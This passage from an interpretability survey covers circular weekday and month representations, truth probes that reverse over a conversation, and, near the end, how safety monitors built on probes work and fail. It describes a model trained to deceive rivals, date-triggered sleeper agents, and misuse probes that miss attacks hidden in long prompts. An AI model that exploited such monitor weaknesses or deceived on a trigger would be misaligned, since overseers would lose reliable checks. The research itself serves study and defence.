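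To test whether the model uses these circles, the team set each one to the position of a chosen sum. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The intended month became the likely answer when averaged over all prompts, but results on single prompts were less regular, and steering "three months after January" mostly failed. The team also had to make the circles ten times their natural size, which is why Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

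Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output overlapped unusually strongly with the directions for the answer to plain sums. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on sums, from 81% to 37% on months and from 92% to 41% on weekdays (with offsets of at most one cycle). Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced accuracy only to 86%, 78% and 90%.

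The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the activation. On the hours task, 17 of the neurons have one weighted sum that mainly reads the starting hour and another that mainly reads the offset. The Clock algorithm also uses such products to add angles. Two of the neurons track whether the sum being computed is odd or even, and removing them moved probability from the correct answer to its immediate neighbours.

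Weekdays fit the account less well. The copied sums were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5, while steering the number circles worked best with Saturday as day 0. Feucht and colleagues call this "messy" and do not claim to know how the model numbers the days. They are confident that it uses the addition neurons because of what happened when those neurons were removed. They also do not settle how later layers turn 14 into February, whether other models do the same, or whether Llama counts backwards in this way.

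### Why overwriting the input circle worked

Engels and colleagues changed the model's answers by overwriting the starting day's point on the weekday circle, at that day's token in early layers, and took this as evidence that models compute with the circle. The two results are compatible because where a model stores a value is a separate question from how it calculates with it. According to Feucht and colleagues, Llama copies the offset to the last token around layer 15, copies the starting day there shortly afterwards, and adds the two in layer 18. The effect of overwriting faded at layers 15 to 17, when the model no longer uses the original copy.

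Overwriting the circle therefore changes an input to the addition. If we move August to October, the later layers add 6 and 10 and get 16, which corresponds to April. A model would give the same answer whether it rotated around the circle or looked the answer up in a table. The experiment shows that later layers read the starting value from the circle, but not how they calculate with it.

Converting months to numbers does not preserve the circle, because December and January are neighbours on it but become 12 and 1. If the network's response is continuous, it has to cover the whole distance between 12 and 1 in a single step around the circle. This does no harm as long as no input falls between December and January.

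Karkada and colleagues showed that word statistics are enough to produce a circle of months, so the circle need not exist to help the model calculate. Which circle is useful for changing the model's answer depends on the token and layer. At the starting month's token, it is the circle of months. At the last token, it is the number circles in layer 18 and the circle of months again a few layers later.

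### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

A curve fitted to a model's activations for different days also passes through points that no prompt has produced. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, Not a Ring* that if these points belong to the model's representation, ordinary inputs should sometimes produce activations there, and those activations should affect the model as a value between two days would.

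Part of their test relies on an earlier finding about how models respond to small changes in activations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the activations after the first layer from those of one prompt to those of another. The output barely changed at first, changed quickly at a boundary, then settled again. Untrained models have no stable regions, and the boundaries become sharper with training and model size. If natural activations usually lie in stable regions, high sensitivity to small changes suggests that an activation is unnatural.

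Gupta and colleagues fitted a closed curve through the seven weekday centroids in layer 2 of Llama, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They then moved the activation at the weekday's token around this curve in equal steps and measured how much each step changed the layer 28 activation at the end of the sentence. The change was small near each day and large between days, so the layer 28 activation went around the week in seven jumps.

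They also computed the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each coordinate in layer 28 changes with each coordinate in layer 2. Its overall size had seven minima around the curve, one at each weekday. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the days like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title. The next table shows how many times more sensitive each of the three tested models was between the days than at them.

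| Model | Movement along the curve | All directions together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The contrast is strong along the curve but slight overall, and in GPT-2 XL the overall contrast almost disappears. The evidence for the steps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the points in between are unnatural in every respect.

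The seven steps might also just reflect the seven weekday names among the possible next tokens. Excluding all 14 weekday tokens from the output weakened the pattern but did not eliminate it. The pattern also appeared in other tokens, which were no more similar to the weekday names than random tokens were.

### Early and late steering

Wurgaft and colleagues steered a model smoothly from one day to the next at layer 28, at the last token before the answer. Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurement with the same kind of question and also found a smooth response at layer 28, but at layer 2, at the weekday's own token, the response changed in steps.

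Their explanation is that a change so close to the output passes almost directly into the scores of the possible answers, so a point halfway between Monday's and Tuesday's activations gives both days some probability. When the change is made after layer 2, the later layers can still push the activation towards one day or the other. We would therefore expect smooth steering near the output even if the model represented the days as seven separate states. Goodfire's own summary of the steering work describes the model's outputs as seven clusters in a rough circle, with a path fitted to them.

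### Time of day

If the circle is continuous, late Monday should lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues plotted Mistral 7B's activations for phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and found the early version shifted towards Sunday and the late version towards Tuesday. They concluded that the circle can represent intermediate times, although they noted that their earlier plots showed nothing between neighbouring days.

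Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama with sentences that gave a day and a clock time. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the hours filled the circle evenly, with noon at the day's centroid, 11 p.m. would be about 24 degrees past that point. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts similar in size to those from clock times. The original plots did not include this comparison.

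Llama represents the time of day mostly outside the plane of the weekdays. The direction of greatest variation in these activations followed the clock time and was almost perpendicular (88 degrees) to that plane. To test which part the model uses, the team calculated the average hour it would predict after prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day along the curve changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move off the curve, along the difference between late and early prompts, made the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. The point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday on the curve therefore does not represent Wednesday night.

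### Uncertainty between two days

A point between two days could instead mean that the model is unsure which day is right. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences expressing five degrees of preference between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". They read the layer 28 activation at the final full stop of each sentence.

As the preference became weaker, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle. For pairs of days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the curve's radius, while the activations stayed about as close as before to the direction of one of the two days. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's direction instead. The average over all the activations would fall between the two days, where there are few individual activations, so plotting only averages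 could make the path look continuous when it isn't.

Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages, gave the same pattern for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the fitted curve interpolates between neighbouring days.

### Weekdays in ordinary text

Artificial sentences might not produce the activations that fall in the gaps between weekdays, so the team also collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens from web pages, each ending in a weekday. They used a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the weekdays and examined the rest. At first the gaps looked full, because activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days.

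To find the cause, they replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six. The preceding text shifted all seven days by roughly the same amount in the same direction, without rotating them. When they subtracted the average of each excerpt's seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared. Most of the points that had seemed to lie between days belonged to a complete set of seven that the context had shifted together.

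All these activations come from tokens that name a day, so they were already likely to cluster around the seven days. The experiment is less informative about days that a text implies without naming. Even a named day leaves only a faint trace at later tokens, where the circle shrank to about a tenth of its size and probes identified the day little better than chance.

### How far the evidence goes

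Gupta and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They tested only one concept, which naturally has just seven values and so may be unusually likely to form separate states. They used the same kind of fitted curve as Wurgaft and colleagues, and a different curve through the seven centroids might pass through less sensitive regions. They also don't know why stable regions exist, or whether low sensitivity reliably indicates that an activation is natural.

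One proposed explanation is error correction. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions has to handle interference between them, which it could do by suppressing small disturbances. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by turning early activations towards various directions. In six models, it took a larger turn to make later layers respond when the direction was an even mixture of two concepts, such as wealth and gender, than when it was either concept alone. Error correction predicts this difference if those concepts are among the model's own features. Random directions showed no such difference. The result supports the idea of stable regions but doesn't establish which points on a weekday curve are natural.

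The evidence from time of day and uncertainty supports the same conclusion and does not depend on the sensitivity measure. For weekdays in Llama, seven separate states currently explain the results better than a continuous ring. The results are still consistent with the claim that weekdays need more than one dimension, because Engels and colleagues' definition of such features does not require points between the days.

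### What changes for probes and steering

A continuous readout of a complete circle must give some pair of opposite points the same value. If natural activations occupy only seven separate clusters, this is still true of the fitted curve, but the tied points can lie in gaps that no ordinary input reaches. A readout can then give each cluster its own number, with any jumps confined to those gaps.

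The simplest way to read the day from seven clusters is to train seven linear probes, each separating one day from the rest, and pick the day whose probe scores highest. If the clusters formed a regular heptagon, each probe would point at its own day, and picking the highest score would be the same as picking the nearest corner. The seven directions would all lie in one plane, so together they would carry no more information than a cosine and a sine, but training them doesn't require knowing the order of the days or assuming a circle.

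Comparing the seven probes is safer than using one alone. If uncertainty moves a Monday halfway to the centre, its score on the Monday probe falls from 1 to 0.5, below the 0.62 that a definite Tuesday gets on the same probe. But all seven scores halve, so the Monday probe still gives the highest. Shifts caused by context are harder to handle because they can move a point towards another day. Probes trained on varied text can use directions outside the plane. This probably explains why Gupta and colleagues could identify the day almost perfectly from web text at the weekday's own token, despite the large scatter within the plane.

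Even if the days form separate clusters, no single vector can steer every day forward by one, because the proof of this used only the seven points. Adding the difference between two centroids still changes one day to the other, but steering by half that difference is no longer meaningful. In an early layer, it puts the activation near a boundary, where a small further change can determine which day the model later uses.

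The choice between separate detectors and a curve also arises for quantities with many values. Gurnee and colleagues describe the character count in a line of text both as a family of discrete features and as a one-dimensional manifold, and treat these as two views of the same representation. For weekdays, the experiments that tested points between the named days favour the discrete view.

### Concepts that could form a continuous circle

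A fair test of continuity needs a concept whose values go all the way round the circle, and Gupta and colleagues suggest colour. The loop of colour names that Modell and colleagues found is again a limited set of points. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that colour representations in models trained only on text weakly match human colour perception, and that the match peaks in the middle layers and drops sharply towards the output. A negative result in such a model might only show that it represents hue poorly.

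Models that also process images are more promising, because a researcher can show them any hue. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, extracted directions for six colours from three such models and used them to make one model describe a red rose as blue. Nearby hues had similar representations, but hues that share a colour name were closer together than their physical difference would suggest. A continuous range of hues could therefore produce steps at the boundaries between colour words, so a test would need many hues within each category as well as across the boundaries.

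Clock time measured to the minute has 1,440 values a day. The experiments on weekdays found that time varies mainly along one direction, so the first test should be whether 23:50 and 00:10 are close together in the model's representation. Dates have 365 values, and Modell and colleagues found that they lie on a loop. The steering test would need access to a model's internal layers, which OpenAI's embedding service does not provide.

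A test on angles could avoid words by using images of an object turning through a full circle. The closest existing result comes from the small video model of Wurgaft and colleagues, in which a car's position varies continuously and steering along a closed curve moved the car smoothly. Real frames fall between the fitted points in that case, although the car's position does not repeat.

How far a spoken word has progressed is a continuous quantity whose values don't need names. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (2026) studies models that turn sound into a series of activations, usually 50 per second. It measures whether the activation moves around a circle at a steady rate during a word and completes almost a full turn by the word's end. A 0.4-second word produces about 20 activations, so natural inputs do occupy intermediate points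 on the circle. To show that the model uses those points, researchers would still need to shift an activation from a quarter of the way through a word to the halfway point and check whether later layers respond as if the word were half over.

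## Context experiments: when the direction for truth or ethics reverses

Within one kind of prompt, a single direction is often enough to distinguish true statements from false ones, as expected for a concept with only two values. But Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a direction that classifies statements correctly at the start of a conversation can classify true ones as false and false ones as true a few turns later.

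### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues ran their main experiments on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weights model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions, balanced so that "yes" was right as often as "no". They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and saved the activation at the answer token. Because they supplied the answers, they could see how the model represents answers it would never give. They then trained a logistic regression on the activations from 90% of the questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

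To summarise the probe's performance, let φᵢ⁺ be its score for the factual answer to question i and φᵢ⁻ its score for the other answer. The margin is

Σ (φᵢ⁺ − φᵢ⁻).

The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall than nonfactual ones, and negative when the probe scores them in the reverse order. A context that shifts all scores by the same amount does not change the margin.

Without a preceding conversation, the probe cleanly separated the answers to new questions. The team then added a short conversation before the questions, which opens with the user saying that today is opposite day and asking for the opposite of every real answer. Two more turns give examples, such as answering "Yes" when asked whether the Earth is larger than the Sun. The margin fell sharply after the opening turn and became negative after the examples. A probe for ethics, trained in the same way on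 ethical questions, also reversed. Both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

The model's own accuracy on general factual questions also dropped, from 99.0% to 11.8%. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suspected that the probe had learned to identify the answer that fits the context, which in ordinary prompts is also the true answer.

### What training on opposite day repaired

To separate the two, the team trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, with labels that always matched the facts. They also chose a layer where the probe worked on held-out general questions in every context they planned to test.

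They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One was an excerpt from a published conversation in which a language model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres of the body in some Indian traditions) and ends up calling itself a god.

The new probe kept reading general factual questions correctly throughout both conversations, but its margin became negative on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The model's accuracy followed a similar pattern.

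| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The extra training thus made the probe robust to little besides the kind of inversion it had seen. The original probe, trained without opposite day, gave similar results on the conversation topics. The reversal was as clear for chakras as for a model's consciousness. One could object that nobody knows the right answers about a model's consciousness, and that "factual" here just means the answer that denies it, but this objection is weaker for chakras.

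The choice of layer and training method doesn't explain the reversal either. The reversal appeared as soon as a probe could read factuality, about a third of the way through the model, and persisted in later layers. The team also tried contrast-consistent search, a method for finding a truth direction without labels by requiring consistent scores for "yes" and "no". These directions often did worse than chance on the conversation topics, and after a long conversation many of them failed even on general facts.

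### Roles and stories

In another test, one copy of a language model argued that it was conscious and a second copy argued that it was not. After a few turns, the probe's reading of the consciousness questions flipped back and forth as the model took each role. The facts had not changed between turns, and the model's knowledge probably had not either. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representation follows the role the model is playing rather than anything like a belief.

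Stories had much less effect than the conversations. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, which the model supplied at the user's request, barely moved the margin for questions about the story. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model moved it somewhat more. It made little difference whether Gemma had written its side of a conversation. When the team repeated the user's half of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, they saw a similar reversal.

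A change of role can undo part of the effect. After the chakras conversation, the team added one exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin for chakra questions moved a long way back but did not become clearly positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general factual questions shrank, though the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

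Within the Gemma 3 family, the 12-billion-parameter model showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed. The smallest model may be worse at using a long context.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much less change. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model adopted the identity in every test, but its truth representation changed little. False claims that the figure would have believed did score higher than false claims he would have rejected. Fine-tuning on answers in character raised the scores of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

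Sturgeon and colleagues scored complete statements, while Lampinen and colleagues scored a "Yes" or "No" given in reply to a question. The meaning of a bare "Yes" depends on the question and the speaker, so its activation may be more likely to reflect whether the reply suits the role. But the studies also used different models and prompts, and no experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

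### Steering that changes direction

Activations at the answer token come too late to change the answer, so for steering, Lampinen and colleagues trained another probe one token earlier to predict whether the right answer was "Yes". With no prior conversation, pushing the activation along the probe's direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to every question. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "No" to chakra questions.

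After the consciousness conversation, steering still worked in the original direction even though the factuality probe had reversed. The steering and probe directions come from different tokens and predict different things, so a reversed probe does not imply reversed steering. The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses the factuality direction to choose its answers.

### Truth, mode and their product

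We can describe the opposite-day reversal with two variables. Let t be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let the mode m be +1 if the context calls for true answers and −1 if it calls for false ones. Then tm is +1 whenever the answer is the one the context calls for.

| Answer | Context calls for | t | m | tm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True answers | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| False | True answers | −1 | +1 | −1 |
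| True | False answers | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| False | False answers | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In ordinary contexts m is always +1, so t and tm are equal. No amount of data from these contexts can show which one a probe has learned. What a better probe could do depends on what the activations contain.

Let t be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let m be +1 in ordinary mode and −1 in inverted mode. If the activations contain only the product tm, a true answer in ordinary mode and a false answer in inverted mode have the same activation, so no readout, however complicated, can distinguish them. Someone who knows the mode from another source can still recover t by multiplying tm by m, because m² = 1.

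If the activations contain tm and m along separate directions, the four cases form a rectangle with the two true answers at opposite corners. A linear probe cannot separate the true answers from the false ones, for the same reason that it could not recognise an unmarked rod, but multiplying the readouts of tm and m does separate them.

If t has a direction of its own as well, a single linear probe can read truth in both modes. Suppose the part of the activation that carries t has length a, the part that carries tm has length b, and the two are perpendicular. With unit vectors e and f for their directions, the difference between true and false answers points along

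a·e + b·f in ordinary mode and a·e − b·f in inverted mode.

A probe along the ordinary-mode difference responds with strength a² + b² in ordinary mode and a² − b² in inverted mode. If b is larger than a, its reading reverses in inverted mode, even though the truth can still be read. Training on both modes fixes this because tm no longer predicts the label, so the probe must rely on e.

### Negation

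The best-studied case of such a product predates the work on conversations. Earlier work had found that probes for true and false statements can fail on negated ones. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) traced this failure to two directions. One separates true from false statements in general, and the other also separates them, but with opposite signs for affirmative and negated statements. The two-dimensional space spanned by these directions appeared in several models, including Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B.

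Here the mode is the statement's polarity (whether it is negated), and the product is the truth of the statement without its "not". For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is true (+1) and negated (−1), so the product is −1, which marks "Paris is in Japan" as false. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found a direction for each of these three variables in Llama 2. One direction separated true statements from false ones, a second, perpendicular to the first, separated statements by whether their un-negated versions were true, and a third separated negated statements from un-negated ones.

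*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured how complete the reversal can be. It scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfect reversal. A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. A general truth direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements. The cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements was −0.415. In the model where the truth part has length a and the product part has length b, this cosine is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²), so the product part would be about 1.6 times as long as the truth part.

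### An experiment with allies and rivals

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested the same idea on deception. The prompt stated a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claimed to be an ally or a rival. Reinforcement learning taught Gemma 2 9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The code letters for the two answers changed on every trial, so a probe could not succeed just by predicting the letter.

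In the final layer, a probe trained only on allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when the user was a rival. The same scores gave an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the game prescribes, so the low score does not necessarily mean that information was lost. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the true bit on the same activations. It had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

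A reversal can also come from the choice of probe rather than from the model. Jayabahu instructed Llama 3.1 8B to deceive rivals and compared two probes on one version of the instructions. One probe was trained on ally prompts with those instructions, and the other on ally prompts with different instructions. Both scored perfectly on allies, but on the same rival activations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

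*Compressed Computation* (2025) offers one reason why so many probes still work outside their training data. It studies a toy network that represents both a plain feature and the exclusive-or of two features, which is their product up to a sign. A probe needed much larger weights to read the exclusive-or than to read the plain feature. The usual training penalty on large weights would therefore favour the plain feature, even when both fit the data equally well. In real models, the exclusive-or evidently does not always need much larger weights.

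Jayabahu's repair has limits much like those of opposite-day training. Because the prompt states the bit, the successful probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. When the model instead had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, probes trained on allies and rivals with the stated bit scored as low as 0.282, although newly trained ones reached 1.000. The better truth probe was also a poor steering vector, since pushing activations along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful in the trained Gemma model. This fits the earlier point that reading and steering need different directions.

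### Why one correction does not cover every conversation

In the table of truth and mode, each context has a single mode. That works for opposite day, which inverts every answer, but not for the chakras conversation, where the mode would have to be −1 for chakra questions and +1 for general facts. More generally, *Representational Geometry Reveals How Context Structures Concept Spaces in Language Models* (2026) found that context shifts each concept differently, in a pattern partly shared across six model families.

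There may therefore be many modes, each with its own product. Training on opposite day stops the probe from using the product of truth and opposite day, but it can still use others. This would explain why the repaired probe still reversed in the conversations. Alternatively, the activations may no longer contain a separate truth signal for chakra questions after that conversation. Training a probe on chakra questions both with and without the conversation would help to distinguish these explanations. If the probe worked on new questions in both contexts, the truth signal would still be there.

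### Rotation without reversal

Context often turns the truth direction without reversing it. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) instructed four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, with and without background text. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one, then measured the angle between the difference with the text and the difference without it.

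The two differences were nearly perpendicular in early layers. The angle between them fell to a minimum in the middle layers, then levelled off or grew again. Text that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the direction further than text that agreed with it. The angle never reached zero, but this is weak evidence that context always changes how a model represents truth, because a difference between two single activations includes much besides truth, and this noise pushes the measured angle towards 90 degrees.

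Instructions alone can also change the truth direction. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on bare statements pointed in quite different directions from probes trained on statements with an instruction to assess their truth. Control instructions of the same length had a smaller effect, but in most layers they also produced directions with low cosine similarity to the bare-statement directions.

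### When order of mention reverses a direction

A clear reversal occurs when models look up facts in a prompt. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models pairs of facts such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." and measured how the activation at the last token changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Averaging this change over many prompts gave one vector for the switch. When the order of the two facts was reversed, the vector for the same switch pointed in nearly the opposite direction. The cosine between the two vectors was −0.93 in Qwen2.5 7B, −0.82 in Gemma 3 4B and −0.85 in Llama 3.1 8B.

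Zhou explains this by supposing that the activation h is a sum of two parts,

h = c + aₚ,

where c depends on the prompt's facts and aₚ only on whether the question concerns the first fact or the second. Switching from Alice to Bob adds a₂ − a₁ if Alice comes first and a₁ − a₂ if Bob does. The direction for order of mention stays fixed, and only the names at its two ends change places.

This comes close to the case in which activations contain only a product. If t is the person in the question and m is the order of the facts, then tm is the position of the relevant fact. In tests with new names, the position explained between 29% and 66% of the variation between questions, depending on the model, while the person explained none. Adding the vectors to questions about new lists of four facts made the models answer with the intended fact in 84% of cases for Qwen, 54% for Gemma and 36% for Llama.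 A vector for "ask about Bob instead of Alice" would work only on lists where the two appear in the right positions.

### Why a flip is not yet non-orientability

None of these reversals shows that truth, ethics or order of mention is non-orientable. To show that, researchers would have to follow the concept's direction in small steps around a closed path of contexts and find an odd number of sign reversals by the time they return to the start.

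Negation offers only two contexts, with none in between. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also examined whether truth has a phase, like a position on a circle, and concluded that the apparent phase was just the change of sign. The opposite-day conversation has several steps but does not return to its starting point.

The two-sided argument comes closest to a loop, since the model takes one role, then the other, then the first again. The sign of the reading reverses with each change of role, so it is back to the original sign when the model returns to its first role. This is expected if the reading is a product of truth and role, whereas on a Möbius band the sign would still be reversed after one trip around. The loop is also only approximate because the transcript keeps growing.

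Lampinen and colleagues' margins come from a fixed probe, so we cannot tell from them how the truth direction changes between the two signs. The direction may turn until it is perpendicular to the probe and keep turning, or it may shrink to zero and grow back on the other side. The probe's response passes through zero in both cases. In the model with lengths a and b, a gradual change of mode turns the direction if a is greater than zero. With the figures for negation, the turn would be about 115 degrees. If the activations contain only the product, the direction shrinks to zero.

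A non-orientable case could combine these two kinds of reversal. Suppose two routes lead from ordinary mode to inverted mode. Along one, the truth direction gradually turns through 180 degrees, while along the other it stays on the same line, shrinks to zero and grows again pointing the opposite way. Going out by one route and back by the other turns the line through half a circle, as on the Möbius band. Researchers could look for this by fitting a new truth direction at many contexts on both routes and applying the dot-product test described earlier.

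### Measurements round loops

Several studies from 2026 measured how directions change when carried around closed loops in trained networks. The net change after one trip around the loop is called the holonomy. The half-angle direction comes back negated, so its holonomy is multiplication by −1.

Most of these loops are tiny, which all but rules out a sign reversal. A direction can reverse around a loop only if the loop surrounds a context where the direction vanishes or jumps. If the direction is nonzero and changes continuously everywhere inside the loop, we can shrink the loop to a point without changing whether the direction reverses. It can't reverse at a single point, so it doesn't reverse around the original loop either.

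Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, studied small image classifiers. They moved an input image around a small circle, estimated the rotation that best aligns the activations near each point with those near the next, and multiplied the rotations together. "Gauge-invariant" means the result does not depend on which axes describe the activations. Their method excludes reflections, so it could detect a half-turn that reverses two directions but not the reversal of one direction alone. They state that the measure is local and is not evidence of a topological effect.

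A more basic problem with the measure is that the paper defines it as aligning, at each step, two clouds that contain the same points with the same centre. The best rotation between identical clouds is no rotation, whatever the network does. The main results are mostly between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, so they may be largely numerical noise.

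In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) ran a preregistered test on Gemma 2 2B using small loops in planes spanned by pairs of sparse autoencoder vectors. Each loop's radius was 0.6% of the activation's length. Richards calculated how much a pair of directions rotates around each loop, measured from the next layer, per unit of loop area. Richards predicted more rotation in planes spanned by two active vectors than in planes spanned by one active and one inactive vector. At 390 activations from Wikipedia text, the planes with two active vectors showed about 26% less. The difference may reflect stretching and shearing rather than meaning, since a measure of this distortion explained about 40% of the variation in the gap.

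This method would miss a sign reversal even on a large loop. It calculates the angle from the off-diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix. If the loop negated both directions, the matrix would have −1 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so the calculated rotation would be zero.

In *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, Grant and Wang (2026) used loops that do not shrink to a point. They linked five paraphrases of each of 60 facts in a ring, and made six more rings by linking facts with the same relation. They used a sheaf, which gives each sentence its own small space of numbers and specifies how to compare neighbouring spaces. They multiplied the best alignments between neighbouring spaces round each ring and measured how far the product was from the identity (no change). The distances were between 2.5 and 3.1, compared with about 4 for random alignments. No model differed significantly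 from a comparison with shuffled paraphrases (p = 0.10 to 0.33).

These alignments can include mirror images, so the method could in principle detect a sign reversal. But Grant and Wang report only the size of the change. One reversed direction would contribute a distance of 2, but ordinary rotations could produce the same distance. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) also reports only the size of its holonomy defects, which average about 4.4 in Llama and Gemma and 5.5 in Qwen.

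To detect a reversal, researchers would have to carry one concept's direction around the ring, aligning it at each step, and check whether it returns with its sign flipped. Even then, paraphrases of a sentence may be too far apart for each alignment to be reliable.

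## Consequences for monitoring safety-relevant properties

Most monitors answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. A circular concept need not be a problem for such a monitor, because many questions about a circle concern only one part of it. A single direction cannot answer some other questions, even when each concept involved is simple.

### How laboratories use probes

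The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini is not linear. It passes each token's activation through a small neural network, takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens, and reports the highest average. Its test error was 2.64%, compared with 6.18% for a linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt. (Both figures count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.)

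This gap comes from the difficulty of combining many token scores into one, not from the shape of the concept. The linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts because it averaged its scores over mostly harmless tokens. A version that reported the peak of a running average of the same kind of linear score missed under 2% of them, so the linear direction had picked up the attacks. However, this version also raised false alarms on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

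Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* also studies probes for detecting misuse, including linear probes that read every layer. Probes for detecting the model's own lies are further from use. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### One stretch of a cycle

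The weekend is one unbroken run of days, so a probe with a single direction and a threshold can detect it. The probe can still miss a weak signal. On the regular heptagon, a Saturday activation falls below the weekend threshold if uncertainty pulls it 40% of the way to the centre. A circular probe avoids this because it uses only the angle.

Questions of this kind could matter for models that misbehave only on certain dates. Anthropic's "sleeper agents" of 2024 wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Years do not repeat, so a single threshold separates 2023 from 2024. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cites linear probes as a way to catch sleeper agents. Such probes test for signs that the model is about to misbehave, and a monitor that can find those signs does not need to read the date.

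A monitor would need a cyclic readout only if it had to detect the trigger itself and the trigger recurred. Even then, a backdoor that activates every weekend would occupy a single stretch of the weekly cycle. To test whether topology matters, researchers could train one model to misbehave at weekends and another to misbehave on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, then compare one-direction and two-direction probes on both models.

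### Emotions

Psychologists often arrange emotions in a circle by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated the person is). In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for this circle in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. For each of 27 emotions, they averaged the last token's activation over short texts labelled with that emotion, then subtracted the average for neutral texts. They also asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words, and searched for two directions in the space of these vectors that reproduced the ratings.

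In Llama, the two directions correlated with the model's ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, but high correlations are easy to get with only 27 points to fit. In a harder test against human ratings of 44,728 words, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal.

The evidence that emotions form a ring is weaker than the plots suggest. Sun and colleagues measure circularity by dividing the points' average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of that distance. They got 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3 8B and 2.76 for Qwen3 14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.83, so only Llama's emotions clearly look more like a ring than a disc.

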